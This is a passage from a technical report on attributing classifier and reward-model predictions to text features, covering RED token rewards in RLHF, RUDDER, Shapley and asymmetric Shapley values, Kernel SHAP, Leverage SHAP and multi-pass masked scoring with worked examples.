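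The guarantee holds only if the base reward and the shaping term use the same discount and the potential stays fixed while the policy trains. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives a potential from predictions of answer length, gives both conditions. RED meets them because its reward model is frozen during this stage.

If neither the best policy nor the average update changes, any benefit has to come from faster or steadier learning. RED may achieve this because its rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to $R(x, y) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$, the final score minus the reward model's output just before that token. When the earlier output predicts the final score well, the subtraction removes the part of the score that earlier tokens had already determined, so token $t$ is no longer credited or penalized for them. When it predicts the final score poorly, the subtraction adds noise.

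### Results against PPO, RLOO and attention-based credit

Li and colleagues tested RED with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions from the Nectar dataset, summarizing Reddit posts from TL;DR, and giving helpful and harmless answers. For each task, they fine-tuned the base model on example answers, trained a reward model, and then ran reinforcement learning with and without RED.

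Their main baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update and trains a separate value model to forecast rewards. They also used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which has no value model and compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Their third baseline was Chan and colleagues' attention-based credit (ABC), which divides the final reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

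The table gives the PPO results. The reward columns show the average score on test prompts. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to its fine-tuned starting point, minus how often it preferred the starting point, in percentage points.

| Task and base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, ABC | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
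| Nectar, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | not tested | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | not tested | 1.668 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

RED had the highest reward in all six rows, which shows that it helps with PPO's objective of raising the reward model's score. It is less clear whether the answers got better, because GPT-4's margin rose a lot in three rows and barely moved in the other three.

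Direct comparisons with plain PPO were somewhat more favourable to RED. On Nectar, GPT-4 preferred RED's answers 33% to 19.5% with LLaMA and 41% to 29% with LLaMA3, and the rest were ties. On TL;DR, it preferred them 51.5% to 43.5% and 51.5% to 46%. All these percentages are multiples of 0.5, so each comparison probably used about 200 prompts. If so, the TL;DR differences could easily be due to chance. Twenty human participants also preferred RED's answers to PPO's, 42% to 23.5% on Nectar and 46.5% to 36.5% on TL;DR.

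The gains were smaller with RLOO, where the reward rose from −0.079 to 0.253 on Nectar and from 0.202 to 0.205 on TL;DR. On the third task, a second model scored how harmful each answer was. RED lowered the harm score in all four PPO-based comparisons and raised the helpfulness score in three of them. With RLOO, it raised both scores, and the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%.

### RUDDER and the condition it sets

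Li and colleagues took the idea from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for training game-playing programs whose rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. RUDDER trains an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a game step by step, to predict the final return (the total reward for the game) at every step. Each action's reward is then the difference between consecutive predictions.

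Their theory explains why this difference is a good choice. Let $\tilde q(s_t, a_t)$ be the return that the program can expect after action $a_t$ under the original, delayed rewards. They prove that a redistribution leaves no reward to expect in the future, at any step, exactly when the average reward for each action is

$$\tilde q(s_t, a_t) - \tilde q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

A program can then judge an action by its immediate reward, without waiting to see how the game turns out. According to the theory, imperfect redistributions still keep the best policy but speed up learning less.

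Adding RUDDER to PPO raised final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games, lowered them in 23, and sped up learning in 32. The benefit was clearest in games with long-delayed rewards. In *Bowling*, where the reward came only at the end of the episode, RUDDER reassigned it to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two attribution methods that use gradients or pass relevance back through the network. They preferred differences between consecutive predictions because the other methods use information from later in the sequence, which makes the rewards noisier. Leaving out later text is a weakness for SP-PI, since a reader who wants to know why a finished review got its label needs scores that take the later text into account.

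The appendix to *RUDDER* contains the formula that SP-PI uses, with a predefined constant as the starting value. In the ideal case it describes, the network predicts the expected outcome at every step. The starting value is then the average outcome over all sequences, and each score is the change in expected outcome after one more step. If the network can't be relied on to predict the outcome at every step, Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that one must use another attribution method.

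RED and SP-PI both drop this condition, since they read a head at positions where ordinary training never used it. Nikulkov tested how this affects reward models by training seven in the usual way and measuring how often they picked the better of two answers. Their accuracy was 84% to 94% on complete answers, but fell to 48% to 60% when they were given only the first half of each answer, where chance is 50%.

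The differences between consecutive outputs were even worse. In the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, or a typical jump of about 3.0. The typical distance between an intermediate output and the final one was only about 3.7. Since a single token could move the output almost as far as the rest of the answer did, and most tokens are filler, token rewards from such a model must be largely noise.

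Nikulkov's remedy resembles Maystre and colleagues' training on prefixes. It adds two terms to the loss, one that pulls each intermediate output towards the final output and one that pulls it towards the next output. With Llama 3.1 8B, the typical jump fell to about 0.24 and accuracy on half-answers rose from 51% to 85%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5%. The gain on half-answers varied a lot between models, and the smallest was from 52% to 58%. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains a reward model on partial answers, but gives short prefixes less weight because good ones are harder to tell from bad ones.

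In one of Nikulkov's examples, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer has 10 where it should have 8. The ordinary reward model's output fluctuates throughout the list. After the extra training, the output drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

Classifiers may be less erratic than this, since Maystre and colleagues' standard IMDB classifier was nearly as accurate on short prefixes as a specialist. SP-PI is probably more trustworthy for sentences than for words. A score is the difference between two predictions however long the feature is, so the noise stays about the same, while the real change is usually larger for a sentence.

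### Better training as evidence of accurate scores

Even if RED's token rewards improve training, there is little evidence that they identify the tokens that mattered, so they give little support to SP-PI's scores.

The comparison with ABC is the best evidence. ABC divides the same final reward using attention weights, and it did worse than plain PPO in all four of the PPO comparisons above that included it. How the reward is divided evidently has some effect, and consecutive differences divide it more usefully than attention weights do.

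However, training can work despite large errors in the token rewards. Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. RED beat PPO with a single reward at the end even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among an answer's token rewards. An attribution with that much noise would be of little use to someone checking a misclassified review.

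Part of the gain also does not depend on which tokens get the credit. In another test, Li et al. spread the leftover $R(x, \varnothing)$ evenly over the tokens, so that the total matched the original score. In theory this does not change the best policy, but the test reward on Nectar with LLaMA fell from 3.475 to 2.772, which removed about a third of RED's advantage over PPO. He et al. raise the same doubt about earlier methods that derive token rewards from a model of complete answers, noting that nobody has shown whether the gains come from better credit for tokens or from extra information entering the training.

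*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, scoring each token by estimating how much the reward would change if a meaningless token replaced it. These scores were used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Average accuracy was 50.6% without token scores and 52.6% with them. It rose to 53.8% when training used only the size of each token's effect and ignored whether the token had helped or hurt, which an attribution is also meant to show.

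Li and colleagues checked the token rewards directly by asking 20 people whether the rewards highlighted the most important words. The participants judged 97% of the examples reasonable. This is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, since the participants were judging which words ought to matter and could not see which ones affected the reward model's output.

Finding known mistakes is a harder test. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that token-level scores learned from final outcomes can rank complete answers well but locate errors unreliably when the format changes. Nikulkov tested error location on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A model with the extra training on intermediate outputs, but no labels for individual steps, scored 44.9 out of 100. ABC scored 24.7, and a much larger model trained on labelled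 steps scored 78.3. A reward model trained on intermediate outputs does seem to produce information about where an answer goes wrong, but RED used ordinary reward models without that training.

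## Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

A feature's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over every order in which the features could be added to the text, whereas SP-PI uses a single coalition for each feature. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In attribution, the features correspond to the team members and the model's output to the earnings.

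Let $v(S)$ be the target class's logit when the text keeps only the features in coalition $S$, and let $N$ be the full set of $n$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

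### All eight coalitions of the three-word review

SP-PI needed only the prefixes of "Never dull, moving". Shapley values also need logits for the other coalitions, such as "dull" alone. With invented values for those, the full table is:

| Words kept | Positive logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| dull | −3 |
| moving | +2 |
| never dull | +1 |
| never moving | −1 |
| dull, moving | −1 |
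| never dull, moving | +3 |

Three words can join in six orders. Each row below gives the change in the logit as each word joins.

| Order of joining | never | dull | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, dull, moving | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| never, moving, dull | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| dull, never, moving | +4 | −3 | +2 |
| dull, moving, never | +4 | −3 | +2 |
| moving, never, dull | −3 | +4 | +2 |
| moving, dull, never | +4 | −3 | +2 |
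| Average (Shapley value) | 7/6 | 1/6 | 5/3 |

The top row is the reading order, and its entries are the SP-PI scores of −1, +2 and +2. SP-PI therefore takes the marginal contributions from one order, where Shapley averages over all six. (The match is exact only because the example ignores the difference between cutting a text off and masking the rest.)

Averaging corrects the strangest SP-PI score, the one for "never". It goes from −1 to about +1.17, because in three of the six orders "never" comes after "dull" and raises the logit by 4. The score for "moving" hardly changes.

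The score for "dull" is only 1/6 because its positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The word contributes +2 or +4 when "never" is already there and −3 when it isn't, and no single number could convey both effects. The low score doesn't mean that the word hardly matters, since deleting it from the full review lowers the logit by 4.

Shapley values are also more even across redundant cues. In "Wonderful. Superb.", the words' SP-PI scores were 2.5 and 0.3, while each word's Shapley value is the average of those scores, 1.4.

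### The axioms

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. Efficiency, which Kariyappa and colleagues call local accuracy, requires the scores to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the change in output from the empty text to the full one. The null player axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output, whichever coalition of other features it joins. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither. Linearity requires a feature's score under the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its scores under each.

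Under the fourth axiom, linearity, if the logits of two models are added or averaged, each feature's score for the combination is the sum or average of its scores for the two models. Linearity also means that a word's score for the gap between the positive and negative logits is its positive-class score minus its negative-class score. Scores for probabilities can't be derived from logit scores in this way, because softmax isn't linear.

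Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP. They state the uniqueness result with a different set of properties: local accuracy, missingness (a feature absent from the input scores zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score can't fall. Symmetry has to be a separate assumption, although they treat it as redundant, because scoring by a single fixed order, as SP-PI does, has all three properties and gives different scores. Symmetry is the only one of the four axioms that SP-PI doesn't satisfy.

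Uniqueness also holds only for a given $v$. The axioms don't define what it means for a word to be absent, and a different mask token would change the logits and therefore the Shapley values. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

Some critics reject Shapley values for explanation altogether. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for features that are irrelevant to a prediction and zero for relevant ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem doesn't match what people want from an explanation. "Dull" is a small example of this mismatch, because someone asking what would happen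 without the word wants to know about the drop of 4. The axioms don't show whether 1/6 is a useful answer.

### The case for a natural order

Symmetry is the axiom that Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, propose to drop. Their scores average marginal contributions over the orders with any weights that add up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(B_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^\pi)\big]$$

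$\pi$ runs over the orders, and $B_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. A weight of $1/n!$ on every order gives ordinary Shapley values. Putting all the weight on the reading order gives SP-PI, apart from the difference between truncating the text and masking it. Every choice of weights preserves efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom.

Frye and colleagues want attributions to reflect known causal relationships. If one feature determines another, the two carry the same information, so symmetry splits the credit between them, but a user may prefer to give it all to the cause. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to give zero weight to every ordering of the features in which the cause comes after its effect.

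Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then computed asymmetric Shapley values, placing age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. It predicts several of the later features, so placing it before them gives it credit for the information they share.

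Their experiment closest to SP-PI uses a recurrent network that reads one second of a brain recording, in 178 time steps, and classifies it as seizure or not. They added the time steps only in chronological order. Averaged over the data, the asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the whole recording. As a check, they trained a separate classifier on each prefix of the recording, and the accuracy of these classifiers closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores.

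So scores in time order can show how much of a sequence a model needs, but they are a poor guide to which part matters. As Frye and colleagues point out, each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous brain activity, so the first 25 steps aren't systematically more informative than any others, and they got the credit because they came first. The comparison also changed both the ordering and the way missing steps were filled in. Frye and colleagues ignored the steps present when filling in missing ones for the ordinary values, but used fillings that fit those steps for the asymmetric values.

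In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) cite psychological theories that people explaining a chain of events in time tend to assign credit or blame mainly to the root cause. Asymmetric scores are closer to this tendency. The reading order also has a practical advantage, because it needs only prefixes, which are ordinary pieces of text, whereas other orders require the model to process fragments such as "dull, moving".

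### The case against

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky et al., 2023) shows what goes wrong when features interact. Two features interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ordinary Shapley values divide this difference equally between them, while a fixed order gives all of it to the later one.

This accounts for the +2 that SP-PI gives to "dull". Alone, "never" has a logit of −1 and "dull" has −3, so "never dull" would have −4 if the effects added up. Its actual logit is +1, so the interaction is +5. SP-PI gives "dull" its own −3 plus the whole +5. For "Wonderful. Superb." the interaction is −2.2, and SP-PI assigns all of it to "superb".

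In one example from Kelen and colleagues, two independent features are drawn from the same normal distribution and the target is $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$. The features have identical roles, but if $X_1$ comes first, $X_2$ gets three times as much credit for explaining the target's variance. If the target is $X_1 X_2$, the second feature gets all the credit. People usually put a feature first to favour it, but in these examples doing so reduces its credit. Kelen and colleagues found much better behaviour in generalized additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. Language models aren't built that way, and words can interact, as in negation.

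Heskes and colleagues give an even simpler example. A network outputs 1 if two random bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one bit leaves the expected output at 1/2, so when the bits differ, each gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If we declare that the first bit precedes the second, with no causal influence between them, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even though the network and the data are the same.

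Reading order is also probably not a causal order in the sense that Frye and colleagues intend. The opening of a review influences what the reviewer writes next, but the reviewer's opinion probably shapes both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that asymmetric values can behave inconsistently when the outcome causes the features, and sentiment classification looks like such a case. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal assumption would cancel the benefits of their method.

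Averaging over orders is the better default for explaining the label of a finished review. A causal model does process text in order, but that describes its computation and doesn't justify crediting "dull" with the effect of the phrase "never dull". Reading order makes more sense for questions about time, such as how early in a document the prediction settles.

### Kernel SHAP as a regression

The formula for Shapley values suggests computing marginal contributions one pair of coalitions at a time. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values by fitting a straight-line model to the outputs. The model gives each feature a fixed score and predicts the logit of any coalition by adding up the scores of its members:

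$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

The method chooses the scores that minimize the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\,\big(v(S) - g(S)\big)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$. The weights are what make the answer equal the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, fits the same kind of model with weights chosen by rule of thumb, and in general doesn't recover them.

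For the empty and the full text, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit must therefore be exact at both ends, which gives two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

The second of these is the efficiency axiom, built into the fit.

Multiplying $w(S)$ by the number of coalitions of the same size gives the total weight of each size $i$, which is proportional to $1/(i(n-i))$. An implementation can sample a size with probability proportional to its total weight, draw a random coalition of that size, and then fit an unweighted regression to the sampled coalitions. With ten features, sizes 1 and 9 each have a probability of about 20%, and size 5 has about 7%. Because there are ten coalitions of size 1 and 252 of size 5, a particular single feature is 70 times as likely to be drawn as a particular set of five.

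The three-word review is small enough to solve by hand. With $n = 3$, every coalition of one or two words has the same weight. The scores must add up to 3, so the predicted logit for the review without word $i$ is $3 - \phi_i$. The error for that coalition is then the gap between $\phi_i$ and the loss in logit when someone removes word $i$ from the full review. Each score thus appears in only two squared errors, one comparing it with the word's logit alone and one comparing it with the loss on removal:

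$$\big(\phi_i - v(\{i\})\big)^2 + \big(\phi_i - [\,v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\,]\big)^2$$

Without the constraint, the best choice would be the average of the two targets.

| Word | Logit alone | Loss when removed | Average | After subtracting 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 7/6 |
| dull | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| moving | +2 | 2 | 2.0 | 5/3 |

The averages add up to 4, which is 1 more than the constraint allows. Because all three scores have equal weight, taking the same amount from each meets the constraint with the least added error. Subtracting 1/3 from each gives exactly the Shapley values.

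The scores match even though the linear model fits badly. It predicts a logit of 0.17 for "dull" alone (true value −3) and 2.83 for "never moving" (true value −1). Shapley values are the best additive summary under these weights, but any additive summary leaves out a lot when a review depends on negation.

### Why coalitions have to be sampled

An exact calculation requires the logits of all $2^n$ coalitions. A ten-sentence review has a manageable 1,024, which would take about 11 minutes at the 0.67 seconds that Zhang measured for a 255-token pass on a laptop. Twenty sentences have more than a million coalitions, and 200 words have about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and fits the regression to those.

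The three-word example shows what this does to the scores. Suppose the budget covers only four of the six coalitions between the empty and the full text, and the method picks them as two complementary pairs, such as "never" with "dull, moving". It has to leave out one pair, so there are three possible results:

| Coalitions left out | never | dull | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" and "dull, moving" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
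| "dull" and "never moving" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| "moving" and "never dull" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| none (exact values) | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

The constraint makes every row sum to 3, but the sign of the attribution to "dull" depends on which pair the method happened to skip. The three sampled rows average to the exact values, so the error is due to sampling variance rather than bias.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found the same pattern on real data. They explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times, with fresh samples each time, and found that almost all of the error was variance rather than bias. They also derived a version of Kernel SHAP that is provably unbiased, but its results varied considerably more from run to run, so they recommended the original.

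Covert and Lee prove that the variance of the unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and the original seems to behave similarly. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many runs of the model. Kernel SHAP has no built-in way to tell how many samples are enough, so Covert and Lee also estimate the uncertainty of each score as the samples accumulate, which lets a program stop once the scores are stable. A simpler check is to run the whole method twice with different random samples. If a sentence's score changes sign between runs, its colour in a highlighted review is unreliable.

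Covert and Lee's other improvement was to sample coalitions in complementary pairs, as in the table above. Whenever the method draws a coalition, it also runs the model on the features left out. This reduced the variance considerably, and the widely used SHAP library now samples in pairs too.

### Leverage SHAP

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities copy the regression weights. This is a sensible heuristic, but not the choice that regression theory recommends. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead use leverage scores, which measure how much influence a single data point can have on a fitted regression. Computing these usually requires the whole data table, here with $2^n - 2$ rows. Musco and Witter prove that for this regression the leverage score of a coalition is simply

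$$\ell_S = \binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

Adding this up over all coalitions of a given size gives 1, whatever the size. The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, therefore samples all sizes with equal probability. With ten features, each of the nine sizes has a probability of about 11%, compared with a range of 7% to 20% in Kernel SHAP. Leverage SHAP also samples coalitions in complementary pairs and avoids drawing the same one twice. It reweights the sampled coalitions to correct for the new probabilities, so it still estimates ordinary Shapley values.

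The benefit in theory is a guarantee. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of

$$n \log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}$$

runs of the model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared error of its fitted model over all coalitions is then at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the smallest possible. The number of runs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, instead of doubling with each one. When Musco and Witter first submitted the paper, no guarantee of this kind existed for Kernel SHAP, but Chen and colleagues proved one in 2025.

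A good fit isn't quite the same as accurate scores. For the scores $\tilde\phi$ that the method returns, the guarantee becomes

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where the double bars mean the length of the list of scores as a vector. The number $\gamma$ compares the error of the best straight-line model with the variation that differences between the scores explain. It is large when features interact strongly. On the four datasets small enough for Musco and Witter to compute it, $\gamma$ was below 1 for at least three-quarters of the predictions. For "Never dull, moving" it is about 16. That is one invented review, chosen for its negation, but it suggests that some texts need many more samples than typical tabular data. In Musco and Witter's simulations, the scores from all the regression-based methods became less accurate as $\gamma$ rose.

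Their main result is an average error reduction of about 50% compared with the SHAP library's optimized Kernel SHAP. They used eight tabular datasets and models made of decision trees, for which the Tree SHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values quickly, so they could measure the true error even with many features. They gave each method between $5n$ and $160n$ model runs, repeated every setting 100 times, and excluded from the average the settings where the budget covered all the coalitions.

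The 50% is an average reduction in squared error, so the typical error in a score falls by closer to 30%. The reduction also varied widely between datasets. On the California housing data, with eight features, squared error fell by more than 90% where sampling was still needed. On the four datasets with the most features, it fell by 25% to 51%, or about 35% on average. Scoring a review word by word is more like these larger problems.

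Leverage SHAP also reduces error by less than the earlier optimizations of Kernel SHAP did. On Communities, one of the larger datasets, with $10n$ runs, the mean squared error was 11.8% of the squared length of the vector of true scores for plain Kernel SHAP, 2.3% for the library's optimized version, and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. When Musco and Witter tested the components of Leverage SHAP separately, pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more in every setting of their sample-size experiment.

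None of these tests used text or a neural network. The mathematics doesn't depend on the type of model, so the guarantee still applies, but the size of the improvement may differ. Kariyappa and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP only $2n$ samples in their benchmarks, less than half the smallest budget Musco and Witter tried. With so few samples, sampling error could be a substantial part of Kernel SHAP's scores. MP-PI offers another way to reduce this error, by using intermediate predictions to get several coalitions from each run.

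### When the model's output is random

The above assumes that $v(S)$ is a fixed number for each coalition $S$. A chatbot usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so running the same coalition twice can give different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out which axioms still hold in that case.

Efficiency fails. With two features, the sum of the Shapley values is

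$$\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(N) - v(\{2\})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(N) - v(\{1\})\big]$$

The value for feature 1 alone appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it should cancel. But if the program queries the model separately each time and gets 2.0 and then 1.6, a remainder of 0.2 is left. Averaging several outputs per coalition reduces such remainders but doesn't eliminate them.

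Naudot and colleagues say that symmetry and the null player axiom still hold, but only conditionally. A feature scores zero if adding it never changed the observed outputs. With random outputs this will rarely happen, even for a feature that has no effect on the model. Such a feature will usually get a small non-zero score from noise, so the null player guarantee is weak in practice. They leave out linearity because their application never combines models.

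They fix this by storing the output for each coalition the first time and reusing it. Then $v(S)$ is a fixed number again, and efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom all hold. They acknowledge that the scores may make the model look more consistent than it is, since the scores explain one set of random answers. They illustrated the methods by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis from lists of symptoms. Across different numbers of symptoms, the stored version's scores stayed closer to the standard calculation than those from a method that removes one symptom at a time.

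The problem doesn't arise for a classifier with a classification head. Its logits are computed without randomness, so the same masked text gives the same logits apart from rounding. The same is true of a prompted model if the developer reads the logits of the label tokens, as in SALSA. The problem would arise if the developer could see only a randomly sampled label, or left dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network) turned on.

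Even then, the methods compared in this report would still satisfy efficiency. SP-PI takes every prediction from one run, so the intermediate terms still cancel. Kernel SHAP constrains its scores to sum to the correct total, which it calculates from one measured value for the full text and one for the empty text. Random outputs would make the individual scores noisier, but they would still add up to the total. With a deterministic classifier, the only randomness in Kernel SHAP comes from its choice of coalitions, and more runs of the model reduce it.

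## Multi-pass scoring from masked copies of the text

Kernel SHAP runs the model once for each coalition. This is wasteful with a causal classifier, because the same run can also supply the intermediate predictions, which MP-PI adds to the regression.

### From a random mask to a score

For a text with $n$ features, Kariyappa and colleagues set a budget of passes (runs of the model) and proceed as follows:

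1. Draw a random mask $z'$ and put the mask token in place of every dropped feature.
2. Run the classifier once on the masked text and apply the head after each feature.
3. Match each prediction with its coalition, which consists of the features kept so far.
4. If several predictions from the pass have the same coalition, keep only one of them.
5. When the budget runs out, pool the coalitions and predictions from all passes and fit the regression.

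In step 3, the mask for the prediction after feature $i$ is $z' \odot z_i$, where $z_i$ is row $i$ of the triangular matrix from single-pass inference. An entry of this mask is 1 only if the random mask $z'$ kept the corresponding feature and the model has already reached it.

Step 4 is necessary because reading a mask token doesn't change the coalition. In "never ... moving", the predictions after "never" and after "never ..." both belong to the coalition {never}. MP-PI assumes that cutting a text off gives about the same output as masking the rest of it, so these two logits should be nearly equal. A developer could measure the error in that assumption by comparing the discarded logit with the kept one, without running the model again.

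The regression also needs the logits of the empty and the full text for its two constraints. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that standard implementations impose these constraints by giving both texts a very large weight. A random mask rarely leaves the whole text intact, so it makes sense to include one unmasked pass.

That unmasked pass is enough to reproduce SP-PI. It yields $n-1$ coalitions between the empty and the full text, each one feature larger than the last, and the regression can fit all of them perfectly:

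$$\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_i = p_i^c - p_0^c \qquad \text{for every } i$$

Subtracting each equation from the next gives $\phi_i = p_i^c - p_{i-1}^c$, which is SP-PI's score. SP-PI is therefore MP-PI with a single, unmasked pass. Kernel SHAP can't produce scores from one pass. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, note that its regression has no unique solution if the sampled coalitions are too few or too alike to separate the features.

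### Seven coalitions from four runs

The review "Never dull, moving" has seven non-empty coalitions, so Kernel SHAP needs seven runs to cover them. MP-PI needs four:

| Text given to the model | Coalition after word 1 | After word 2 | After word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never dull, moving | never | never dull | never dull, moving |
| ... dull, moving | none | dull | dull, moving |
| never ... moving | never | never (repeat) | never moving |
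| ... ... moving | none | none | moving |

The next table shows the scores after each pass, computed from the invented logits in the Shapley example. Each distinct coalition counts once, with equal weight.

| Passes so far | never | dull | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full review | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| and "dull, moving" | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| and "never moving" | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| and "moving" | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

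The first row matches SP-PI exactly, because the example again ignores the difference between cutting off and masking, and the last row gives the exact Shapley values. The scores do not improve steadily. After two passes "dull" has gone from +2 to −2, and giving every word a score of 1 would have been closer to the Shapley values. "Moving" then appears in only one coalition besides the full review, so the regression has little data for estimating its score.

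Covering every coalition of a text's $n$ features takes $2^{n-1}$ passes. At least that many are needed because $2^{n-1}$ coalitions include the last feature, and each pass yields only one of them. That many are also enough, because any coalition without the last feature appears partway through the pass that adds the last feature to it. A ten-sentence review needs 512 passes instead of 1,023 runs, which is only about half as many, and a longer text would still need far too many.

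MP-PI has a larger advantage when few passes are allowed. Kariyappa and colleagues allow $2n$ passes, or 20 for a ten-sentence review. Kernel SHAP would get one coalition from each pass, while MP-PI gets several.

### Keeping everything after the last sampled feature

A mask that drops the end of a text wastes the positions there, because the coalition has stopped growing. Kariyappa and colleagues give an example with six features. A mask that keeps features 1, 3 and 4 yields three coalitions:

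$$\{1\},\ \{1,3\},\ \{1,3,4\}$$

If the mask also keeps features 5 and 6, the same pass yields those three and two more:

$$\{1,3,4,5\},\ \{1,3,4,5,6\}$$

Nothing is lost, because causal attention prevents features 5 and 6 from affecting the earlier predictions. MP-PI therefore always keeps every feature after the last one that it sampled. If it samples $i$ features and the last of them is feature $j$, the pass yields

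$$i' = i + n - j$$

coalitions. Suppose a developer draws masks for a ten-sentence review with Kernel SHAP's usual probabilities. The average pass would then yield 5 coalitions without this rule and about 6.6 with it. Twenty passes would yield about 130, although some of these would be repeats from different passes.

Under this rule, every masked text includes the last feature. This leaves only four possible texts for the three-word review, all shown in the table.

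Passes that begin with the same text repeat the same computation. A KV cache would avoid this, as it does in *AttriBoT* (2024), which measures how much each part of a language model's context affects its answer. For example, the passes "never dull, moving" and "never ... moving" both begin with "never", so the second could reuse the cached computation for that word.

### Nested and correlated coalitions

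Kernel SHAP draws its coalitions independently, whereas each coalition in an MP-PI pass contains the one before it. As a result, 130 coalitions from one pass carry less information than 130 independent ones. If a pass keeps the first sentence, all its coalitions include that sentence, and any unusual effect the sentence has in combination with the next one kept influences nearly all the predictions from the pass.

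This correlation doesn't by itself make the scores wrong on average, but it affects how many passes they need to converge. The passes are independent of one another, so with enough of them the proportion of each coalition in the pool approaches a fixed value. If those proportions and the regression weights are right, the scores converge on the correct values.

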